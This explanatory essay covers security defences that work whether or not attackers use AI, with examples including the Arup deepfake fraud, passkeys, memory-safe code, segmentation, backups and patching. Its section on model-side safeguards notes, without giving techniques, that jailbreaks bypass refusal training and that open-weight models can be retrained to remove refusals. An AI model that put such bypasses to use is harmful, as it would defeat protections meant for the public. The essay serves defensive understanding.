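# Security and monitoring that work whether or not the threat comes from AI

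## What these defences are and where the idea comes from

Some security measures protect a system whether the attacker is a person, a person using AI, or an AI system acting without anyone's direction. Examples include strong logins, prompt software updates, screening DNA orders and testing wastewater for viruses. Most of these measures predate today's AI, but since about 2024 researchers on AI risk have argued that society should invest in them because controls on AI models will sometimes fail.

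Payment fraud shows how these defences differ from those built specifically against AI. A finance clerk gets a call in which a cloned version of the chief financial officer's voice asks for an urgent transfer. The company could give the clerk a deepfake detector, software that judges whether a voice or face is synthetic. The detector helps only if it recognises this particular fake, and it is no use against a good human mimic. The company could instead require the clerk, before any large payment, to hang up, ring the officer back on a number already on file and get a second employee to sign. This rule works against a clone, a mimic or a forged letter because it checks whether the officer gave the order, however the request was produced.

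The engineering firm Arup lost about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to a fraud of this sort in January 2024. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to legislators from June of that year, describes the case without naming the firm. An employee in Hong Kong received a phishing email from someone posing as the chief financial officer at the British head office. The email led to a group video conference about supposedly confidential transactions. Police believe the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public footage, so the employee was watching a recording rather than talking with anyone. The fraudster then ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

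Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim. It declined to confirm the amount, according to ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*, so the figure comes from the Hong Kong police and government.

The fraud ran through email, video and text messages, and a video detector would have examined only one of them. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put the suspicions aside. According to a notice from the Macao Government, staff discovered the deception only when they contacted head office. Doing so a week or two earlier would very probably have saved the money. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that he would call the episode "technology-enhanced social engineering", meaning that the criminals deceived people and did not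 break into any of the firm's systems.

The phone number used to check a request must come from the company's own records, not from the suspicious message. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) therefore specifies pre-verified numbers, along with agreed "safe words" for sensitive conversations. A second signature adds little if the second signatory attended the same fake meeting. The Arup fraudsters had already faked a whole group of colleagues, so deceiving a second viewer would have taken almost no extra effort.

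### Two senses of "AI-independent"

People call a defence "AI-independent" for two different reasons, which are easy to confuse. A *source-neutral defence* gives the same protection whether or not the threat comes from AI. An *AI-free tool* is a defensive tool with no machine-learned component. The call-back rule is both, but a defence can be one without being the other.

The Hong Kong police recommend testing a suspicious video call by asking the person to turn their head up, down, left and right, and watching for anything odd in the image. The test needs no AI, but it catches only deepfakes, since a human impostor can turn his head too. It would have exposed the Arup recording, which could not respond to any request. It may not keep working for long, though. Greig made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with open-source software. He found the result unconvincing, but it was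 an executive's first attempt. The police also recommend checking a request for money with a phone call, which remains useful advice as deepfakes improve.

Google's Big Sleep is the opposite case, an AI agent that helps security researchers find weaknesses in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it reportedly foiled an attempt to use one such weakness in 2025. Although the tool is AI, the software repairs it leads to shut out human and AI intruders alike.

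A *flaw*, or vulnerability, is a weakness in a system that someone could use to cause harm. An *exploit* is the code or technique that makes use of it. A *patch* is the maker's correction, which protects a machine only after the owner installs it. Suppose a hospital's file server has a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. This is a *zero-day* flaw, which has no patch because the maker has had zero days to write one. The maker then learns of the flaw and releases a patch on Monday, but the hospital doesn't install it until three weeks later. During those three weeks the server has an *n-day* flaw, one that the maker has disclosed or fixed but that remains open on machines without the update. The hospital could have closed the flaw on Monday by installing the patch, but before then it could only limit how far an intruder got.

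A *false positive* is a harmless event that a monitor wrongly flags. For illustration, if a company received 5,000 genuine calls a month and its deepfake detector had a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector would wrongly flag about 50 of those calls every month. Calling back does not involve flagging anyone, but it delays every payment the rule covers by a few minutes, and nearly all of those payments are legitimate.

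### Why not rely on safeguards in the models?

The main alternative is to act on the AI through *model-side safeguards*, which are measures that a developer applies to a model or to access to it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version, which is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, suppress its dangerous capabilities, monitor what users ask of it, vet the users, and guard the model's *weights* (the learned numbers that determine what it does) against theft. A refusal that users cannot get around protects every hospital and payments office at once, including those that would never have protected themselves.

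A model trained to refuse harmful requests does not always do so. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that refusal training has a relatively shallow effect, mostly on the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a reply. They also list many kinds of *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get round the training. They compare the problem with image recognition, where researchers have written over 9,000 papers in a decade on making models robust, yet an attacker who can inspect a model's internals can still fool it easily. Shah and colleagues conclude that it might not be possible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and they recommend several layers of defence.

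*Open-weight models* are harder to safeguard. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. Users can then retrain it to remove its refusals, and nobody can monitor what they ask it. Bengio and colleagues stress that a release is irreversible, because a hosting site cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded and the developer cannot force anyone to accept a fix. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. By the evidence Bengio and colleagues cite, this resists harmful retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. A determined user can still undo any of these safeguards. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

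A growing number of developers also makes it more likely that one of them will release a model without safeguards or lose control of one. Meta's Llama, for example, leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They cite an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used.

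Bernardi and colleagues also object that restrictions on a model, even ones that work perfectly, block legitimate uses along with harmful ones. A model that cannot discuss virology frustrates the medical student as well as the would-be terrorist. And no restriction on a model hinders an attacker who doesn't use AI, whereas a call-back rule or a patch does.

### From adaptation to resilience

Bernardi and colleagues set out the idea most systematically. They describe a chain of five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it diffuses to users, somebody uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Model-side safeguards intervene at the first two steps. They use *adaptation* to mean taking those two steps as given and reducing the damage at the later ones. The distinction comes from climate policy, where mitigation means cutting emissions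 and adaptation means adjusting to the warming that happens anyway.

Adaptation comes in three forms. One example illustrates all three: a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing emails (phishing that targets particular people) to an arms manufacturer.

- *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company keeps its employees' names and contact details out of easy reach, or the state makes punishment likely.
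- *Defence* lets the attempt happen and stops it from succeeding. Staff learn to spot phishing, and only a few of them can open the most sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval.
- *Remedy* limits the damage after a theft. The company might have planted false documents on its servers, so that the buyer cannot trust what he has bought.

The Arup case fits the scheme reasonably well. Avoidance could have done little, because the fraudsters took their source material from YouTube, as police explained in Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The call-back is a defence, and freezing the five accounts before the money moved on would have been a remedy.

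Adaptation is a wider category than source-neutral defence. All the spear-phishing measures above would work just as well against emails written by a person. But Bernardi and colleagues also suggest that social media platforms require "proof of humanity" from anyone opening an account, a check that depends entirely on whether the visitor is an AI. They offer their scheme as a way to generate candidate measures, and don't claim that any of their examples is worth implementing.

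A year later, Shah and colleagues included a short section on *societal readiness*, in which developers use AI systems to harden society's defences. The aim is for severe harm to still require considerable skill and resources, even when the attacker has AI to help. Their examples include working with power companies to patch flaws, checking wastewater for genetic traces of a growing outbreak, and reducing false positives in systems that watch computer networks for unusual activity. These measures are source-neutral, though they may use AI. The list also includes a tool for watermarking and identifying AI-generated content, which is specific to AI, so DeepMind's category is mixed too.

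The plainest statement of source-neutrality is in a 2026 essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI may make it easier to learn how to build a biological weapon, but an attacker still has to procure materials, gain access to specialised equipment and learn the tacit skills of laboratory work. Society can put obstacles at those later steps now, by screening orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly and tracking dangerous materials. Such measures, they write, "help regardless of whether biorisks are from AI". They cite the precedent of internet worms, programs that spread themselves from machine to machine. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, and the response was better operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and *bug bounties* (payments to people who report flaws) rather than limits on who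 could own a computer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough, when 15-year-olds could knock large shopping sites and search engines offline. They use this history as part of a case against restricting the release of AI models, but that case does not follow from source-neutrality alone, because a country can both screen DNA orders and restrict models.

They call the goal *resilience*, as do Bengio and colleagues, who define it as a society's ability to "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to shocks and harms". Against cyberattacks, requiring a second proof of identity besides the password helps an organisation resist. Dividing its network into segments helps it absorb an attack, because staff can cut off an infected part while the rest keeps running. Offline backups let it recover without paying a ransom, and reporting the incident helps others adapt. Bernardi and colleagues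 use the word a little differently, to mean a society's capacity to spot a new risk, choose a response and carry it out. A country could be resilient in their sense while its hospitals still had no offline backups. For judging particular defences, the core of the term is the ability of a system or society to resist, absorb and recover from harm.

Bengio and colleagues warn that there is little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work in an AI context, and they draw their own examples from risks that did not involve AI. This matters less for source-neutral defences. An offline backup restores files no matter who encrypted them, so experience with human criminals is also evidence about AI-run attacks. That evidence is weaker where protection depends on how fast or how often attacks come, as it does for a hospital that takes three weeks to install a patch.

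## Why a defence can ignore who is attacking, and when it cannot

An attacker usually has to complete several steps in order. To steal a company's customer records over the internet, an intruder might have to find a server that accepts outside connections, get past its login, gain administrator access, reach the database and copy the records out before anyone cuts the connection. Security specialists call this sequence an *attack chain* or kill chain. Blocking any one step stops the attack, so strong access controls on the database protect the records no matter who or what reaches it.

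### Repeated attempts

The lock protects less the more often the intruder can try again. If each of the five steps succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.3⁵ = 0.24 per cent of the time, or about once in 400 attempts. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The table gives this chance for the chain above and for two improvements to it.

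| Attempts | Five steps at 30% each | One step cut to 3% | One step impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.024% | 0 |
| 100 | about 22% | about 2% | 0 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | about 91% | 0 |

Cutting one step's success rate to 3 per cent makes the chain ten times less likely to succeed, but an attacker can cancel that by trying ten times as often. Cost normally prevents this. If an attempt takes $100 worth of skilled labour, a success costs about $41,000 on average against the original chain and $410,000 against the improved one. If software makes the attempt for $1, those figures fall to about $410 and $4,100. Cheap repetition therefore weakens any barrier that works only most of the time, but not one that always works.

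Few barriers always work, but some come close. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman, writing in the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, gives the example of passkeys, which replace the password with a secret key held on the user's device. The user has no password to reveal, so phishing emails collect none, whether the attacker sends one or 10,000. Passkeys block only that step, though, and an attacker might instead persuade the help desk to register a new device. Newman makes a similar point about formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The specification may be wrong, or someone may trick an authorised user. Defenders therefore look for a *chokepoint*, a step that nearly every route to the harm must pass through. In the Arup fraud, the chokepoint was the release of the payment, which is where a call-back rule applies.

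The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. If 30 per cent of companies run a vulnerable program and the target doesn't, the ten-thousandth attempt to exploit it fails for the same reason as the first. The attacker does better by trying 10,000 different companies. Attackers also learn from failures, and a defender who notices the early attempts can block later ones.

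The steps may not be independent either, since an attacker who is good at one is probably good at the next. A long chain gives little protection if every step is easy. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws, on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which would imply a success rate of about 96 per cent on each step if the steps were independent and equally hard. Ten attempts give only a rough figure, and the network had no active defenders.

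### The race between intruder and response

Active defenders matter because a barrier need not hold for ever if help arrives in time. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, applied this old principle of vaults and burglar alarms to computer networks. His condition is

P > D + R

where P is the time the barrier delays the attacker, D the time the defender takes to detect the attack and R the time the defender then takes to stop it. Suppose a company needs 90 minutes to detect an intruder and respond. A barrier that takes two hours to break holds, with half an hour to spare. One that takes five minutes gives the intruder 85 minutes inside.

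Nobody can say how long a firewall will hold against a new attack, so Schwartau suggests assuming that the protection time, P, is zero and measuring the exposure, which is detection time plus reaction time (D + R). In his example, a system detects an intrusion in 10 seconds, the alert takes two minutes to reach someone, that person takes five minutes to get to a keyboard, and the repair takes two more minutes. The owner then has to ask what an intruder could do with 9 minutes and 10 seconds of unlimited access.

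Real exposures can be far longer. Intruders broke into the credit agency Equifax in May 2017, went unnoticed for 76 days, and took records on about 148 million Americans (Murphy and Stone, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025). Exposure can also continue after detection. Mosk cites research on zero-day attacks in which the flaw stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days, and a mean of 34, after someone detected the attack.

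The position of the alarm also matters. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on physical security, starts counting delay when the defenders first detect the intruder, and matches the total delay to the guards' response time. By that count, a thick fence beyond the reach of any sensor adds no delay. Similarly, a thief who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords can spend a month guessing them on his own computer without setting off an alarm.

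A faster attacker lowers P in the condition. If an AI system needs ten minutes for a job that takes a person two hours, a barrier that relied on those two hours fails even though nobody has changed it. Murphy and Stone cite a security company's demonstration in which AI agents stole data orders of magnitude faster than in similar earlier attacks. Fast attacks are older than today's AI. Schneier on Security's *The Speed of Security* (2003) described worms infecting the globe in minutes and recommended having trained people watch the alarms around the clock, though people are slow to respond to an attack that lasts minutes.

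A defender can avoid the problem by setting the delay himself. If a bank holds every payment to a new account for 24 hours, a person and a machine both have to wait 24 hours. The customer still has to check the account during that time.

### Layers that fail together

Many company networks of the 1990s had a guarded perimeter and a trusted interior. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, point out that an intruder who got through the perimeter often met little further protection. The usual remedy is to add layers of defence. If two layers each fail against 10 per cent of attacks, and their failures are independent, both fail against only 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1).

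Now suppose a fifth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both layers at once, such as a stolen administrator password. This shared cause occurs in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent of attacks. Each layer also fails on its own in 8 per cent of attacks, and those failures coincide in 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64 per cent. Both layers therefore fail in about 2.6 per cent of attacks, more than double the first estimate.

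A third layer with the same weakness hardly helps. Three independent layers would fail together 0.1 per cent of the time, but with the shared cause the figure is still about 2.05 per cent, and adding more layers cannot bring it below 2 per cent. Removing the shared password would help more. Figures from accidents may also understate the danger, because an attacker deliberately looks for the shared cause.

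In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder advised designers to minimise the subsystems that different parts of a system share, and to require two parties to agree to a dangerous action. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarise this advice. The two parties need separate grounds for agreeing, which a second signatory at Arup's fake meeting would not have had. Similarly, two detectors built on the same AI model may miss the same attacks.

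### When both sides invest more

Attackers and defenders both get better tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides increase their effort together. For zero-day flaws, their model predicts that this helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Suppose a system contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender independently finds *D* and fixes them. The attacker can use only those the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

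*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If a system has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find two, the attacker can expect to find 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 flaws that the defender hasn't fixed. That figure rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight each and zero at ten. It rises at first because two brief searches rarely find the same flaws, and falls later because a thorough defender has already fixed almost everything the attacker finds. Similarly, a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as good as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk to the gap.

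Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A fully defended point stops an attack at that point.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- With less investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it gets through anywhere.

Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time, an average of two missiles get through in an attack of ten, and 20 in an attack of 100. The defender cannot just keep adding interceptors, because they would interfere with each other.

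Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing for later work, but their conditions suggest how defences against it would scale. An email filter that catches 80 per cent of phishing messages resembles the interceptors, because if attackers send ten times as many messages, ten times as many get through. A call-back rule applies to payments rather than messages, and a company can check every large payment.

The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, so in practice the defender reaches the favourable end only by finding flaws faster than they appear. It also leaves out the possibility that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender, since a flaw that both find gets fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

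In April 2026, Project Glasswing gave a small group of large US organisations early access to Mythos Preview, which allowed Mosk to study the defenders' half of the question. He compared the firms in that group with Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model, and found that the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. He found no measurable change in the number of their flaws that attackers exploited within three months, compared with large firms outside China that did not yet have access. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a doubling, but not a moderate rise or fall.

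So attackers do not seem to have been using the additional flaws. This fits an older argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla, discussed by Garfinkel and Dafoe, that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender, so defensive searching removes few of the flaws attackers have. It may be too early to tell. Mosk notes that, before the launch, attackers had already largely developed the zero-day attacks they used in those months, so any benefit would come with a delay. The attackers also had no access to Mythos, so this was not a case of both sides scaling up.

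*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) put AI agents on both sides of hacking contests in which each team attacks the other and defends itself. It found no statistically significant advantage for attack or defence under its stricter definitions of a successful defence. The defending agents succeeded only 23.9 per cent of the time when they had to keep the service available, and only 15.2 per cent when they had to prevent every intrusion. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that attack and defence are equal. The balance can also differ by field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity.

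Murphy and Stone raise what seems the most serious practical objection, that many defenders won't increase their effort at all. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication. In the ten-flaw example, if the defender finds two flaws and never improves, an attacker who goes from finding two flaws to finding all ten goes from 1.6 usable flaws to 8, and the later stage that favours defenders never comes.

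### Hidden assumptions about human attackers

Companies that neglected security have often escaped attack because attackers had better uses for their time. Other defences also depend, less obviously, on the attacker being human. One way to find these defences is to imagine an attacker who never gets tired, writes fluently in any language, has read every equipment manual, pays almost nothing for each attempt and has no fear of prison. If a defence would be much weaker against this attacker, it relies on a human limit.

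A CAPTCHA asks a website visitor to solve a puzzle, such as reading distorted letters or picking out pictures of traffic lights. This defence depends on who is attacking, because it assumes that programs are worse than people at recognising images. As programs improve, the site has to make the puzzle harder, and eventually it shuts out more people than programs.

Advice to look for clumsy phishing emails has a similar weakness. Bad spelling and odd phrasing appeared because the fraudster wrote badly or in a hurry. The fraud didn't need them, and a language model writes the same email without them. Checking where a link leads, or using a passkey, doesn't depend on how well the email is written.

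Old equipment that few people understand may be less safe than it seems, because AI could help intruders learn how it works. An intruder might need weeks to understand a factory controller from the 1990s, but an AI system that has absorbed the manual could shorten that time considerably. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make such equipment easier to find, by matching the results of automated internet scans with public records. Saltzer and Schroeder had already ruled out this kind of protection with their principle that a design should not have to be secret.

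The most widespread hidden assumption is probably that skilled labour is expensive. Murphy and Stone cite research from 2017 that put the average time to turn a known flaw into a working exploit at about three weeks. There were far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them, so attackers chose the targets that paid best, and a small firm with poor security could reasonably expect to be left alone. Murphy and Stone predict that AI will change this by doing the work of the missing specialists. Small firms were never safe from worms, which don't select victims by wealth. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files for ransom in 2017, caused over $4 billion in losses but brought in only about $250,000.

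Fear of consequences also protects people. Investigators identify attackers partly from reused code, working hours and other habits, and Murphy and Stone think AI will leave fewer of these traces. Newman argues more broadly, in an essay for the Center for AI Safety, that power grids and water systems have escaped serious damage more because hostile states hold back than because the systems are secure. He worries that AI will give similar power to groups with less reason for restraint. Both predictions could prove wrong if tools for tracing attackers improve.

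Some defences work whether the attacker is a person or an AI, because the attacker lacks something that skill and patience cannot supply. A thief who writes perfect English still doesn't have the key stored on an employee's phone. An intruder on the network cannot encrypt an unplugged backup disk. The need for materials and equipment limits someone trying to make a biological weapon in much the same way.

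## Hardening and patching computer systems

*Hardening* a system means removing ways into it and limiting what an intruder can reach, while patching it means repairing flaws found later. Engineers developed both to defend against human attackers, and most of the measured results also involve human attackers.

### Logins bound to the genuine site

A well-equipped phisher can get past a login code sent by text message. The victim types a password and then the code into a copy of the real login page, and the phisher's software passes both to the real site within seconds. Passkeys and hardware security keys, which follow an industry standard called FIDO, prevent this by tying the login to the site's address.

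Suppose a nurse registers a passkey with her hospital's website. Her phone creates two linked numbers, a private key that she never sees or types and a public key that goes to the hospital. At each login, the hospital's server sends a fresh random number, the phone signs it with the private key, and the server checks the signature with the public key. The browser gives the phone the address of the site it has actually reached. If one letter of that address is wrong, the phone has no matching key, so the fake site gets nothing it can pass on to the hospital to log in as her, even if she doesn't notice the wrong letter.

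Google reported in 2019 that text-message codes blocked 96 per cent of bulk phishing attacks on its accounts and 76 per cent of targeted ones, while no user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. In 2022, three employees of the internet company Cloudflare typed their passwords into a convincing fake login page, but the attackers could not get in without the employees' hardware security keys.

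The main drawback of passkeys is account recovery, since people lose phones and keys and then need the help desk to let them back in. A site that still accepts a password and a texted code as an alternative keeps the old weakness. Passkeys also protect only the login itself. Malicious software on a user's computer can steal the *session cookie*, the small file that keeps the user logged in, and an intruder can use it to enter the account without logging in.

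### Preventing flaws in the code

Programmers who use C or C++ have to manage memory themselves, and they sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes for a patient's name but copies in input of any length. If an attacker sends 300 bytes, the extra 236 overwrite whatever lies next in memory, and with enough skill the attacker can choose them so that the machine runs his instructions. A *memory-safe language* such as Rust prevents this. Either the compiler rejects the faulty program, or the program stops when it reaches the 65th byte. The attacker may still be able to crash the program this way, but he can't take it over.

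The best long-run figures come from Google's Android phone software. Android had 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019, which made up 76 per cent of its vulnerabilities. In 2024 it had fewer than 50, or 24 per cent, and in November 2025 Google reported that the share had fallen below 20 per cent for the first time. Google achieved this by writing new code in Rust, without rewriting most of the old code. This worked because the flaws had been concentrated in new code, since people gradually find and fix those in old code.

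Google also compared the languages directly and found one potential memory-safety flaw in about five million lines of Rust, against roughly 1,000 per million lines in its C and C++ code. That difference, a factor of about 5,000, probably overstates Rust's advantage somewhat, since researchers have had many more years to search the C code, but even a gap a tenth as large would be remarkable. The one flaw Google found was in a section marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks.

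Learning a memory-safe language takes time, and companies are unlikely to rewrite the software in a 15-year-old factory controller. Memory safety also doesn't prevent other kinds of flaw, such as *command injection*, which programmers can introduce in any language. In a command injection flaw, a program passes text from a stranger to the operating system, which runs it as a command. Attackers exploited a flaw of this kind in February 2026 in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust.

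Formal verification can rule out a wider range of mistakes by mathematical proof. The best-known example is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia published a machine-checked proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. Building the tools and completing the proof took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel had taken about two. The work exposed 144 defects in the code, compared with 16 found in earlier testing.

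In their proof of the seL4 kernel, Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler for some processors. Timing remained outside the proof, so an attacker might still learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. The proof also covers only the kernel. A web server running on seL4 can still be badly written, but an intruder who takes it over should not be able to reach a program running alongside it.

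The US military research agency DARPA tested this idea in its HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Engineers rebuilt part of the software of Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter, using seL4 and other verified components. A team of professional hackers started with control of one part of the helicopter's computer system and failed to reach the rest in six weeks. The test is a decade old and the attackers were people, so it cannot show how a current AI model would have done. But if the proof and its assumptions hold, even a better attacker would find no flaws of the kinds the proof rules out. The practical obstacle to wider use is size. The kernel of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, has tens of millions of lines of code, thousands of times as many as seL4.

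### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Most systems will still have some flaws, so defenders also try to make a successful break-in less useful to the attacker. *Least privilege* means giving each user, program or device only the access its task needs. A hospital receptionist's account can book appointments but cannot install software or open the pharmacy database, so a criminal who steals the account can't use it to do either. The drawback is the administrative work of deciding what access each job needs, granting exceptions quickly enough that doctors don't start sharing passwords, and withdrawing access when people change jobs.

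*Network segmentation* applies the same idea to machines by dividing a network into zones and allowing only listed connections between them. In 2013, criminals stole a login from a refrigeration contractor working for the American retailer Target, used it to enter Target's network, and reached the tills, where they collected about 40 million card numbers. The contractor had no need to connect to the tills, and a strict barrier between the two would have left the thieves little they could do with the login.

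The barrier is also a computer, usually a firewall or a remote-access appliance, and it can have flaws. Security appliances and other *edge devices*, which sit between a private network and the internet, accounted for 14 per cent of the flaws that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). In December 2025, according to the alert *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, an attacker entered Polish renewable energy plants, a heat and power plant and a manufacturer through vulnerable edge devices, wiped data and damaged the units operators use to control equipment remotely.

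A *one-way gateway*, or data diode, uses hardware rather than software to make data flow in only one direction. A typical one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor at the other. A power station can use it to send turbine readings to its head office, but neither the staff there nor someone who has broken into their systems can send a command back along that fibre. Because the restriction is physical, it doesn't weaken as attackers improve.

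The gateway is also inconvenient. Ordinary network connections need replies, so it requires extra software on each side, and the sender cannot confirm that a reading arrived. Engineers can no longer adjust the turbine from home. Software updates have to be brought in another way, often on a USB stick, and attackers have used that route too. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, entered an isolated plant on removable drives.

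### Offline backups

A backup lets the owner rebuild if all other defences fail. It has to be out of the intruder's reach, because criminals who encrypt files for ransom look for the backups first. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94 per cent of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57 per cent of those attempts succeeded.

In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread through the network of the shipping company Maersk and wiped the servers that held the records of users and their access rights. Maersk had about 150 of these servers set to copy one another, which protects against one machine breaking down but not against an attack that reaches all of them. One server in Ghana survived by luck, because a power cut had taken it offline. Staff flew its disk to Britain and rebuilt the network from it. The attack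 still cost Maersk up to $300 million.

A backup on an unplugged disk goes out of date, so an owner who restores from it loses whatever has changed since the last copy. Staff need to practise restoring from it, since an untested backup may be incomplete. If an intruder entered weeks before anyone noticed, the backup may also contain something that lets the intruder back in. Restoring a backup also doesn't stop a criminal from publishing stolen data, such as a hospital's patient records.

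### How a fix reaches a machine

Patching begins with *discovery*, when a researcher, a criminal or an AI tool finds a flaw. The next step is *disclosure*, in which an honest finder reports the flaw privately to the maker and usually sets a date for publishing the details, so that the maker cannot ignore the report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long allowed 90 days. It will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). A shorter period gives others less time to find the same flaw, but it also gives the maker less time to repair it well.

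The maker next writes the *fix*. A hurried fix may block the example in the report but miss a slightly different input that triggers the same fault. The maker and then the customer *test* the fix. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Sending an update to a few machines first delays the full release by some hours but limits this kind of accident to those machines.

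*Deployment* is often the slowest step. The hospital has to know which of its machines run the software, find an hour when each can restart, and persuade each machine's owner to accept the interruption. Governments set deadlines partly to speed this up. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. Its November 2021 directive gave federal civilian agencies two weeks by default to fix a newly catalogued flaw. CISA can set a shorter period, and in July 2025 it allowed one day for a flaw in Citrix remote-access equipment. In 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended updating internet-facing services within five days, operating systems and applications within seven, and internal or isolated systems within 14.

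The last step is verification, which organisations often skip. In March 2017, two months before its break-in, Equifax told staff to install the relevant patch within 48 hours. It then scanned its network for unpatched machines, but the scan missed the vulnerable one.

Installing a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. When attackers were using new flaws in Citrix's NetScaler appliances in September 2026, Charles Carmakal of the security firm Mandiant advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before upgrading, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The order matters partly because an upgrade can erase the evidence.

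### Why a fix also informs attackers

Attackers can look for a flaw by comparing a program before and after the update that fixes it. Suppose the old version copies a name into memory without checking its length, and the new version first checks that the name is no longer than 64 bytes. An attacker can guess that a longer name could help them attack machines without the update. Attackers made such comparisons by hand long before language models, but an AI system can now do much of the work. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google investigators found a criminal framework, exploit_agent, built to do this without human approval at each step.

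Keeping a fix secret is a poor solution, because customers can't install a patch they don't have, and attackers can compare versions to find the flaw even if the maker publishes no explanation. The maker can hold back a working demonstration of the attack for a while, which gives defenders some extra time. Defenders also face false alarms. Help Net Security reports that after two patches for the programming language PHP appeared in October 2026, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work, and security researchers had to check each one.

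Hacktron AI, an AI research agent working for defenders, found the BeyondTrust flaw. Google's analysts saw one group of attackers using it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within seven. The NCSC's five-day patching deadline for internet-facing services would have been slightly too long to stop the first group, and a two-week deadline would have been too long to stop any of the six.

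An *interim restriction* protects the machine until the hospital's staff install the patch. They might take a vulnerable service off the internet, allow connections only from known addresses, switch off the faulty feature or filter out the inputs that trigger the flaw. If attackers have a working exploit on day 4 and the hospital installs the patch on day 21, the service is open to them for 17 days. If staff take it off the internet on day 1, outsiders cannot reach it during those 17 days, however quickly they wrote their exploit. But staff working from home may lose access for three weeks, and someone already inside the network can still reach the flaw.

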